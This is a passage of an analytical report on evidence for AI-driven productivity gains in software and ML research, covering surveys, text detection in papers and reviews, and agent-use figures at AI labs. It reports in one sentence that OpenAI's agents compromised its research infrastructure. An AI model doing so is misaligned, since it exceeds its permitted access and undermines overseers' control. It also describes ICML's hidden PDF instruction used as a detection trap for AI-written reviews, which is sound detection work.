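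Participants in METR's first trial, which ended that June, also believed that AI had sped them up, and they were wrong, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of a real speedup. But DORA's respondents did a wider range of work, and many of them may have saved time.

The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) argues that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. According to Google Cloud (2025), teams benefit when they get quick feedback and can change one part of their software without disturbing the rest, while teams with slow processes and tightly connected systems see little or no benefit. Two developers using the same tool could therefore accurately report very different benefits.

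Stack Overflow's latest annual survey ran from 23 June to 5 August 2026 and received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). About 66% of those who answered the question on AI use had coding assistants or agents. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of these users used them every day.

Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that frequent users of the site are therefore more likely to see the survey. This could bias the results against AI, because developers who now ask a chatbot their programming questions have less reason to visit the site.

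According to Stack Overflow, 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of the increase is probably due to a change in the question. Stack Overflow (2025) asked about trust in the accuracy of AI tools, and 46% of respondents distrusted it. In 2026, respondents instead chose the circumstances in which they trusted AI. The 87% includes the 48% who trusted it when they could easily verify its output and the 16% who trusted it only for low-risk tasks. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

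Stack Overflow found that the most common use of AI for development was generating code in familiar areas (67%). In METR's first trial, AI slowed experts down most on the work they knew best, so heavy use doesn't by itself show that AI saves time. However, the tools had improved a lot by 2026.

JetBrains, which makes programming software, also runs an annual survey. @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026) reports that the survey ran from May to July 2026 and that 68% of professional developers used coding agents daily. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports the full results, which cover 28,945 developers. Of regular AI users, 76% said they coded faster and 73% said they were more productive overall. But 58% spent more time reviewing AI's output, and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it. If the 73% and 58% describe the same group, at least 31% of that group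 reported both higher productivity and more time spent reviewing.

Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed over 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the previous year and published the results in January 2026. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked AI's output before committing it. Developers who skip these checks may feel faster while leaving problems for their colleagues to find later.

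The main weakness of these surveys as evidence about speed is that the share of people who feel more productive doesn't show the size of the gain. If 80% of developers say AI has helped them, their productivity could have risen by 5% or by 50%.

There is much less survey evidence about machine learning researchers. Researchers and academics make up 57% of METR's sample, but METR recruited technical workers in general, not just people who work on AI. Anthropic has polled its own staff, who are closer to the population of interest, but the polls are small. Those METR lists range from fewer than 20 people to about 130.

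### Why self-reports tend to be too high

Surveys have tended to find larger productivity gains than experiments. Part of the gap could reflect better tools, because most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later. METR knows of only one study that compared people's estimates with an experimental result for the same people and measure. That was its own first trial, in which developers overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. The repeat trial can't provide a second reliable comparison, because its measured speedup was probably too low.

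The errors may occur partly because people find it hard to imagine how they would have worked without AI. Developers in the first trial were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest than at judging how much AI helped. The survey is more direct evidence because people gave different answers to the months and fraction questions, even though both depend on the same imagined month without AI. This shows the estimates are unreliable but doesn't explain why they would be too high.

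Developers may overestimate how much time AI saves them because it makes their work easier. An hour spent supervising an agent may feel shorter than an hour of difficult programming, and some participants in METR's trial said AI made their work easier. In the JetBrains survey, 48% of regular AI users reported less mental effort, according to IT之家. But AI can save both effort and time, and none of these surveys tested whether respondents mistook one for the other.

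People may also leave out some of the time they spend using AI. If a developer writes a prompt in two minutes, waits ten minutes and spends fifteen checking the result, she may remember the feature as taking two minutes. Waiting can't explain much of the error in METR's first trial, because it took up only about 4% of the time on AI-allowed tasks. It could matter more with agents, which can run for much longer. Developers in the repeat trial found it hard to decide how much time to record. But if developers do other useful work while an agent runs, leaving out the waiting time isn't a mistake.

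There is better evidence that people count new tasks, like the researcher's dashboard, at the time they would have taken by hand, which would produce the gap between the 3x for speed and the 1.4x to 2x for value. Similarly, in a separate analysis of Claude Code sessions, METR estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x on the tasks that seven of its technical staff did with the agent in January 2026. The author thought the true effect on their productivity was substantially lower.

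New tasks can't explain the error in the first trial, though, because developers chose their tasks before the coin flip and METR saw no sign that AI had changed which tasks they did. Asking about value should reduce the errors that come from new tasks but not the others, so the 1.4x to 2x figure could still be too high.

Developers in the first trial overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5, believing it was 1.25x when it was 0.84x. If METR's survey respondents overestimated their value uplift by the same factor, the true range would be about 0.9x to 1.3x. This is only an illustration, because there is no good reason to expect exactly the same error from different people using better tools. But an error as large as the one METR has already observed could remove most of the reported gain.

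### How to run better surveys

METR still thinks surveys are worth running because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work and are fairly easy to run inside AI companies. Randomized trials may become even more expensive as AI improves, because tasks done without AI will take relatively more effort.

METR recommends that AI companies carefully define what they want to measure, and ask about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, because they may be more objective than the people using the tools. This could help, since managers can compare a team's results with what it delivered before. But outside experts misjudged AI's effect in METR's first trial even more than the developers did, and a manager who approved a large AI budget may want to believe it was worthwhile.

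METR would also shorten its survey, because many participants complained of fatigue. To get more realistic estimates of what AI is worth to people, it suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month. It would also ask employers what they would pay and respondents how much they value other useful tools. The 29% of salary that people would give up to keep AI would mean very little if they would give up as much for their calendar software.

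METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether those who forecast 2.5x for March 2027 report an uplift that large then. Both the forecasts and the later reports could still be wrong. Asking participants in a randomized trial these value questions and comparing their answers with the measured effect would be a better test of accuracy.

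## Language model use in machine learning papers and peer reviews

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Papers and peer reviews also provide evidence, because language models leave traces in text. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large yearly conferences such as ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, where other researchers review each submission before the organisers decide which to accept. The traces in these papers and reviews show that AI use is widespread and suggest that it helps people write papers faster, but they are much weaker evidence that it speeds up the research itself.

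### Estimating how much text comes from AI

ChatGPT uses some words far more often than people do. Sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024 were about 35 times as likely as earlier ones to contain "meticulous", and about 10 times as likely to contain "commendable". Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used such shifts to estimate how much review text came from AI, without judging any individual review:

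1. They collected reviews that people had written for ICLR before ChatGPT existed.
2. They gave a language model papers and the conference's reviewing instructions, and had it write reviews too.
3. For each adjective, they counted the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contained it.
4. They treated new reviews as a mixture of the two kinds of sentence, and looked for the mixture that best explained the adjectives in them.
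5. They tested the method on mixtures they had made themselves, where they knew the right answer.

If a fraction α of sentences comes from AI, then:

probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × P + α × Q

P is the probability that a person's sentence would contain exactly those adjectives, and Q is the same probability for an AI's sentence. Both come from multiplying the frequencies of individual adjectives, as if each appeared independently. The estimate is the value of α that makes the collection of sentences most likely.

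Suppose the only marker word is "intricate", which appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 21 of every 1,000 AI sentences. Among 10,000 new sentences, it appears in 30. About 10 would contain it if people had written them all, and about 210 if AI had. If AI wrote a fraction α of the sentences, the expected number is 10 + 200α, which equals 30 when α is 0.1, so the best estimate is that AI wrote 10% of them. With many marker words, each word would give a slightly different estimate, and the method finds the α that best fits all the words together.

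A classifier instead determines whether each text came from AI, which is harder. In the same example, 21 of the 30 sentences with "intricate" would come from AI and 9 from people. Flagging all 30 would wrongly flag 9 sentences written by people and miss 979 of the 1,000 written by AI.

In tests by Liang and colleagues, the mixture method's estimate of the AI share was off by less than 2.4 percentage points. The best classifier they tried was off by 6.2 points on ICLR reviews and 11.2 points on reviews from other conferences.

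Classifiers have since improved. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested a classifier from the company Pangram on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. The papers came from arXiv, where researchers post their work before peer review. Pangram's classifier produced no false positives, whereas the mixture method attributed 1.9% of ordinary papers and 13.1% of literature reviews to AI.

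### Estimates for papers and reviews

The earliest estimates come from the year after ChatGPT's release. Liang and colleagues put the share of AI text in reviews at 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023, up from under 2% at each conference a year earlier. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to papers. The share in computer science abstracts rose from 2.4% in November 2022, about what false positives alone would produce, to 22.5% in September 2024. In mathematics abstracts, it reached only 7.7%.

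Most later figures use Pangram's classifier. Pangram sells the classifier, so it benefits when AI text looks common and easy to detect. The company itself analysed ICLR 2026. ICLR is convenient to study because it also keeps its pages for rejected papers public (*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, 2026). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied the classifier to a sample of reviews for ICML 2026.

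| Text | Method | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS reviews, 2023 | Mixture | 9.1% of sentences |
| ICLR reviews, 2024 | Mixture | 10.6% of sentences |
| Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Mixture | 22.5% of sentences |
| Computer science papers except literature reviews, 2025 | Mixture | 18.9% of papers |
| The same | Pangram | 23.3% of papers |
| ICLR papers, 2026 | Pangram | 9% of papers more than half AI text |
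| ICLR reviews, 2026 | Pangram | 21% of reviews entirely AI text |
| ICML reviews, 2026, where the conference banned AI | Pangram | 48% of reviews at least partly AI text |
| ICML reviews, 2026, where it allowed limited use | Pangram | 63% of reviews at least partly AI text |

The mixture method gives a lower figure for computer science in 2025 than for September 2024, but this probably doesn't mean that use fell. Elazar and Antoniak used a different sample and subtracted estimated false positives, and within their own data the share tripled between 2023 and 2025. Marker words also change as companies release new models and authors adapt their writing, which is partly why Contaldi (2026) studied arXiv without using text detection.

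These figures don't measure how much of the thinking came from AI. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the grammar of human reviews, their estimate of AI text hardly rose. It rose a lot when ChatGPT expanded a person's bullet points into a full review, even though the person had supplied every criticism. In computer science papers, AI text was more common in abstracts, introductions and conclusions than in the sections on methods and experiments. People may use AI just as much for experiments, but the estimates rely on words that AI overuses, such as "meticulous", so they miss its use in coding and data analysis.

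### Do researchers who use AI write more papers?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million papers posted on three websites between January 2018 and June 2024 (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, *Science*, 2025). They treated an author as an AI user from their first abstract that looked AI-assisted. They compared the change in how many papers AI users posted with the change among similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

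AI use was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (mainly social science and law). The increase was largest for people who were probably writing in a second language. It was 43% on arXiv and 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, while for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries it ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN. This pattern makes it more plausible that AI sped up writing.

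But the way the study dates AI use could show a gain where none exists. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of human-written abstracts. An author who posts one paper in a month has a 10% chance of being labeled an "AI user" that month, while an author who posts three has a 27% chance. Authors will therefore tend to be labeled as starting to use AI in months when they post more papers. Contaldi cites a critique that found the same rule produces a positive effect even in placebo tests. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing may depend on productivity and that they haven't shown causation.

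Gains this large are also hard to explain by faster writing alone. Someone who produces 36% more papers in the same hours spends about 26% less time on each. Even if AI made writing instant, writing would have to have taken over a quarter of the work time to explain that gain, and nearly half to explain the 89% gain. That may be true for some people writing in a second language. Otherwise, AI must have helped with other work, the papers must have become smaller, or the estimate is too high.

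Some of the extra papers may be worth less. Papers without signs of AI use were more likely to pass peer review if their writing was more complex, but AI-assisted papers with more complex writing were less likely to be published and got lower scores from reviewers at ICLR 2024. Apparently, reviewers can no longer treat polished prose as a rough sign of careful work.

The main gap for AI research is that Kusumegi and colleagues left core AI fields out of their estimates of output, to avoid confusing the effect of AI tools with the boom in research about AI. Their data also end before coding agents arrived.

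### Growth in submissions

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 3.8 times as many (24,661) in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before.

AI tools probably explain only a small part of ICML's growth. If every author had become 36% more productive, as estimated for arXiv, submissions would have grown to 1.4 times their 2023 level. Other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of 2.8. The obvious candidate is that far more people now do AI research. But AI tools might have contributed more than this calculation suggests, by helping newcomers write their first paper or letting people run experiments faster.

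Contaldi's analysis of arXiv also supports this. Growth across arXiv sped up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, although the acceleration is hard to separate from the recovery after the pandemic. From 2022 until late 2025, the number of papers in its artificial intelligence category grew by 47% a year, while the number outside computer science grew by 8%, the usual rate. The paper is a preprint, and an AI agent collected and analysed the data and wrote the first draft under Contaldi's direction, but the analysis relies mainly on simple counts of submissions.

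The steady 8% doesn't rule out the gains Kusumegi and colleagues estimated. If a fifth of authors adopted AI over three years and each wrote 36% more, the total would rise by only about 7%, or roughly 2% a year.

The pattern changed when more capable agents came out at the end of 2025. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend. Mathematics submissions were 27% above trend, and their monthly count rose from 3,945 to 8,203 in a year. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category did not jump in this way, and those in machine learning were only 5.5% above trend.

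This could mean that agents have increased the output of AI researchers less than that of mathematicians. The increase was generally larger in fields where research consists mostly of reasoning and writing. In particle physics, for example, growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22% a year, while growth in experimental papers fell slightly. Most machine learning papers need experiments, and agents can't make a training run much shorter. But the number of AI papers was already growing so fast that even a large effect could be hard to detect. AI tools may be one reason the growth has continued.

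### What happened when ICML enforced its rules

Conferences responded to AI-written reviews in different ways. ICLR allowed AI use for its 2026 conference but required authors and reviewers to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. AAAI added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. ICML banned AI for some reviewers and let others use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work.

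ICML also hid an instruction in each paper's PDF to detect reviews written by language models, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. A person wouldn't see the instruction, but it told any language model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by chance. They put the probability of even one false accusation in the whole conference at 1 in 10,000.

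The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. ICML rejected 497 papers because the reviewer their authors had nominated was among those caught.

Actual use was much higher than the share ICML caught. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers who were barred from using AI admitted to using it. The true share is probably higher, because the survey excluded the people ICML had caught and other rule-breakers may have been reluctant to answer. Pangram's classifier detected AI text in 48% of reviews of papers under the ban. Some of those reviews may only have been run through a grammar checker, which the rules allowed.

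The trap missed so much AI use because it caught only reviewers who uploaded the PDF to an AI and pasted its answer into the review. It flagged 2.9% of reviews by people allowed limited AI use, although 91.5% of such reviewers in the survey said they had used AI. Its results are therefore a very poor measure of how common AI use is, even though each accusation was reliable.

Of the reviewers who used AI, 76% said it reduced the time they spent and 12.5% said it increased it. These self-reports have the weaknesses described in the section on surveys. ICML ran a randomized trial of the two rules on some papers and reviewers, but didn't measure how long reviewing took. Reviews were about 7% longer for papers where the rules allowed AI, and the share of papers accepted was almost the same under both rules.

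That doesn't show that AI leaves reviewers' judgements unchanged. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews only from 35% to 48%. This difference in AI use was so small that AI could have raised or lowered the scores its users gave by about half a point on ICML's six-point scale without the trial detecting it.

### The cost of more papers

Even if AI lets people write papers faster, the additional papers can slow down other researchers, who have to review them. ICML 2026 needed 90,822 reviews for 23,918 papers in its main track, or 3.8 per paper. If a review takes six hours, reviewers spend about 23 hours on each extra paper. A researcher who saves 20 hours by writing with AI and uses them to submit another paper then takes more time from her colleagues than she saved. The paper may still be worth that time if the result is useful.

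Conferences can spread reviewing over more people. AAAI's programme committee tripled to 28,000 members while submissions doubled, so there were fewer papers per member. But most reviewers are researchers, many of them students or early in their careers, and reviewing still takes time away from their research. ICML reviewers who admitted using AI inappropriately often blamed their workload, so more submissions may also lead to more AI-written reviews.

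AI-written reviews might let more weak papers through. At ICLR 2026, entirely AI-written reviews averaged a score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for entirely human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). People who used AI may have reviewed different papers, so the gap isn't clear evidence that AI is more lenient. If it is, researchers will have to spend more time checking which published results they can trust.

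AI could also remove the bottleneck if its reviews are good enough to replace some human ones. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) claim that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two recent comparisons at medical journals that reached opposite conclusions. Even a good AI reviewer would usually have only the paper, but checking a machine learning result properly can require rerunning the experiment.

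Language model use in papers and peer reviews probably affects AI companies less than universities, because company researchers can use an internal result without waiting for a conference to accept it.

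## Agent use, code output and staff estimates inside AI companies

Researchers at the leading AI companies use agents heavily, sometimes with models unavailable outside the company, and the companies have begun to publish figures on this use. These figures are good evidence that AI does much more of the work than it did a year ago, but weaker evidence about the speed of research, because each company decides what to count and publish.

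### Shares of code

Google says AI generated about 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code staff merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have claimed 90% or more, the figure in the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

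Anthropic's two figures cover different code. The leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which researchers often write for a single use. The 80% figure covers only lines that reached the company's production code and that its records attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because the records omit some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically.

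Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI may not show whether AI speeds up the work. If a researcher asks Claude for a script she could have written in an hour, then spends an hour correcting its mistakes, AI may have written nearly all the code without saving her any time. The share also rises when an agent adds tests she would have skipped, even if she writes as much code as before.

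### Code per engineer

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked unattended for longer.

Combining the two Anthropic figures gives a rough check on the 80%. If engineers merge 8 times as many lines as in 2024 and Claude wrote at least 80% of them, the remaining lines amount to at most 1.6 times the 2024 total (8 × 0.2). Engineers are probably not typing more code by hand than they did in 2024, and one employee quoted by Anthropic hadn't written any for about five months. So much of the remainder is probably automatically generated code or unrecorded work by Claude, which supports Anthropic's view that the 80% is too low.

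Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. The company doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have less reason to inflate the count than engineers with an output target. But AI tends to write longer code, and much of the extra code may matter little. In the GitHub data that Demirer and colleagues analysed, a 17-fold increase in lines of code came with only 1.3 times as many releases. Kwa nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before.

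That assumption may be roughly right about quality. Many people at Anthropic, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Anthropic also had Claude review the changes behind past failures of its claude.ai website, and estimates that automatically reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Neither shows whether the new code is as concise as the old.

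The average amount of code each active contributor ships at OpenAI has also risen several-fold since before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. This average leaves out people who contribute no code. If agents enable managers to make a few small changes, those managers become active contributors and lower the average, even though the company produces more code.

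### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI describes its staff's use of agents in more detail in a September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), and in a November update. Both value each researcher's use of agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives the figures for September.

| Daily use per researcher, 2026 | Mid-August | September | October |
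|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The median rose about fourfold in two months. The 90th percentile was about 12 times the median in August, 7 times in September and 10 times in October. OpenAI concludes that its heaviest users are pulling further ahead, which in relative terms is true from September to October but not from August to October.

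These amounts don't measure what the agents cost OpenAI to run or how much value they add. Researchers don't pay for their own use, so someone can run $2,400 worth of agents a day without believing that they add that much value. OpenAI also counts some people who manage projects or build infrastructure as researchers, so the median doesn't describe only the people who design experiments.

OpenAI's other main measure is the agent-workday, which is eight hours of agent running time. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this equals 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, spread across agents that often run in parallel, including helpers that other agents start.

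An agent-workday measures how long an agent works, not what it accomplishes. An agent that works on a bug for eight hours and fails uses a whole agent-workday, while one that fixes it in five minutes uses about 1% of one. A better model could therefore do more useful work in fewer agent-workdays. In practice, researchers have responded to better models by running far more agents.

By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The August figure of 3.1 was per human workday, so comparing the two directly, which gives a 1.8-fold increase, understates the growth. If researchers work five days a week, the October figure is about 8 per workday, about 2.6 times the August figure.

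*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. OpenAI's September data on parallel use are daily peaks that include helper agents, so one agent that briefly starts three others counts as four. The Free Press Journal reports that the typical research employee's output has risen 124-fold since December. In context, "output" appears to mean the amount of text their agents generate, because nobody at OpenAI claims a 124-fold increase in research.

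### Experiments and requests for help

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than the amount of code or running time. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since it began counting in January 2025. The increase correlates with use of Codex, its coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over the period, which would allow more experiments even without AI.

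August was also an unusual month. After discovering in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI restricted training and then tightened the rules for its Astra models. In the week after the new rules, computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but about 85% of the lost computing power went to other models. Some of August's experiments may have been smaller ones on those other models, or tests of the new security controls. In a count of experiments, each of these counts as much as one that changes how the company trains its next model.

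OpenAI's researchers post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the questions. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Asking AI instead probably saves time for the researchers, who don't have to wait for an answer, and for the experts, who can work on something else. This evidence doesn't depend on counting output, but it doesn't show how much time is saved. A few of the AI's answers may also be wrong in ways that an expert would have noticed.

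### What staff estimate

Companies have also asked their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic has done this repeatedly, with estimates that have risen steeply.

| Group at Anthropic | AI in use | Self-reported productivity with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 engineers and researchers, August 2025 | Claude models of the time | About 1.5x on average |
| Power users, in an earlier system card | An earlier Claude model | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
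| 130 research staff, March 2026 | Mythos Preview | Median about 4x |
| Informal Slack polls, mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | About 6x |
| Informal Slack polls, October 2026 | Most capable internal model | About 12x |

The first row comes from *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), in which staff also reported using Claude for about 60% of their work. The second row comes from a system card (the document a company publishes on a new model's abilities and risks) quoted in *wunan's shortform*.

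The March poll had the most careful wording. Staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This should exclude Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI makes them easy. If the answers were accurate, 4x would be closer to a lower bound on value uplift than an upper bound. But Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

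According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the figure taken literally would mean that Anthropic would be equally well off without AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour without burning out. They would be faster at meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. The post considers a benefit that large very unlikely. Staff who answered 4x could easily have meant something narrower. For example, a researcher who spends half her week coding might answer 4x because AI makes her four times as fast at coding. If AI doesn't help with the rest of her work, she gets through a week's work 1.6 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4)).

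The Slack polls are harder to interpret. The Indian Express describes 12x as roughly the average among staff using the most capable internal model, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae describes 12x as a maximum. If it is a mean, a few very high answers could account for most of it. For example, if nine people answered 4x and one answered 84x, the mean would be 12x. The mean in the system card was well above the median, which suggests that some power users gave very high answers in that case.

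The people who use the newest model most probably also benefit most from it, so their average may not apply to their colleagues. The increase from 1.5x to 12x in little over a year reflects both better models and changes in who answered and what they were asked. The models have almost certainly become more useful, but the eightfold increase doesn't measure how much more useful they are.

### What staff would give up

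OpenAI surveyed 101 people in its research organisation about how much they would give up to avoid losing the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount. When asked separately about computing power, the median answer was 30%.

The headcount answer implies a rough value for the agents. Someone who would give up four members of a ten-person team to keep the agents thinks six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without. If everyone on the team contributes equally, then by that estimate each person with agents is worth at least 10/6, or about 1.7, people without them.

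By the same reasoning, someone who believed agents made the team four times as productive should be willing to give up 75% of the team, and someone who believed the multiple was 12 should be willing to give up 92%. The staff are at different companies and use different models, so their answers don't directly contradict each other. But 1.7x is within the range of 1.4x to 2x that METR's survey found for value, and it suggests that people give much lower estimates when they have to name something they would lose.

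The calculation could overstate or understate the agents' value. Respondents may have imagined losing their least productive colleagues, in which case the agents are worth less than 1.7x. They may also have offered fewer colleagues than the agents were worth because they disliked the idea of losing them. And if they expected to keep older agents, they were valuing only the newest agents' advantage over those, so the total benefit of AI would be larger.

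The computing answer is harder to convert because it depends on how much the team's research needs experiments. It does suggest that researchers value a given percentage of their computing power more than the same percentage of their colleagues. This makes sense if the supply of chips already limits them, and it is a reason to expect a smaller research speedup from making people more productive.

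In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, Infobae reports. This result does not give a clear figure for the speedup, because a researcher might prefer the model for being available at any hour and needing no management, or for doing the work of five engineers.

### A staff survey as evidence of safety

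Staff surveys can also be evidence that AI is not yet helping too much. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development, and cited an internal survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed this argument in May 2026 and concluded that the survey was little evidence of the overall level of risk.

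METR criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Such options can hide gradual change. If staff can say only whether a model could replace a researcher, a model that does half of a researcher's job may get the same answer as one that does a tenth. METR also pointed to its earlier finding that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. It found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative answer, which matters more in a small sample.

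METR objected that the wider argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

Anthropic responded by planning changes to the report, which METR covered in a second review. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report still relies substantially on evidence outsiders can't see, including the survey. METR recommended larger surveys with different framing and finer answer options. The March poll of 130 people had a much larger sample, but that doesn't correct the estimate if most people overestimate AI's benefit in the same way.

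### Incentives

AI companies have reasons to report large gains. They sell the same agents that their staff use, and OpenAI quotes its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can do with AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI had also announced in 2025 that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It then defined the term, measured its own progress and declared success that month.

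AI companies also have reasons to report small gains, because high estimates can alarm regulators, help competitors and make it harder to argue that a model is safe. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the private version and other internal data, and judged that the public version understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. A company could therefore prefer high figures in an essay for customers and low ones in a risk report. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it has a stake in good relations with them because it depends on them for access to their data and uses their models for free in its research.

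Because these incentives conflict, it is hard to correct for them by adjusting every figure down. It is more useful to consider how each figure was produced. Automatic records of code and agent use are harder to get wrong than opinions, and their changes over time are informative if the company keeps its definitions the same. These records support the claim that agents do far more work inside these companies than they did in 2025. Staff estimates support the weaker claim that most users find the agents very valuable.

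Other companies could make such comparisons easier by publishing the same measures. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Google DeepMind released its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, with data on how often agents complete internal tasks. The data are similar to OpenAI's but cover a single period. Google's other examples are harder to compare. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*, thousands of Google staff use Argon, and its agents are helping to translate projects with more than 800,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust, but nobody has said how long the translation would take without them.

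Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI. METR saw more of Anthropic's data, including surveys of AI uplift by team, spending on agents over time, and code output for some research teams. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

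## Which research tasks AI agents do, and how often they succeed

OpenAI and Anthropic have used AI models to review records of their researchers' sessions and judge how much of their agents' work is useful. At both companies, agents finish far more research tasks by themselves than they did at the start of 2026. They still fail at many, and people still choose most of the research directions.

### Success rates at OpenAI

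In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent's success rate limits how much time it can save. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours by hand, and she lets an agent try it first, doing it herself only if the agent fails. At October's 46% success rate, each attempt saves her 83 minutes of work on average. Delegating is therefore worthwhile if writing the instructions and checking the result take less than 83 minutes. In March, the limit was 41 minutes. If the instructions and checks take half an hour, her speedup on such tasks rises from 1.07x in March to 1.42x in October.

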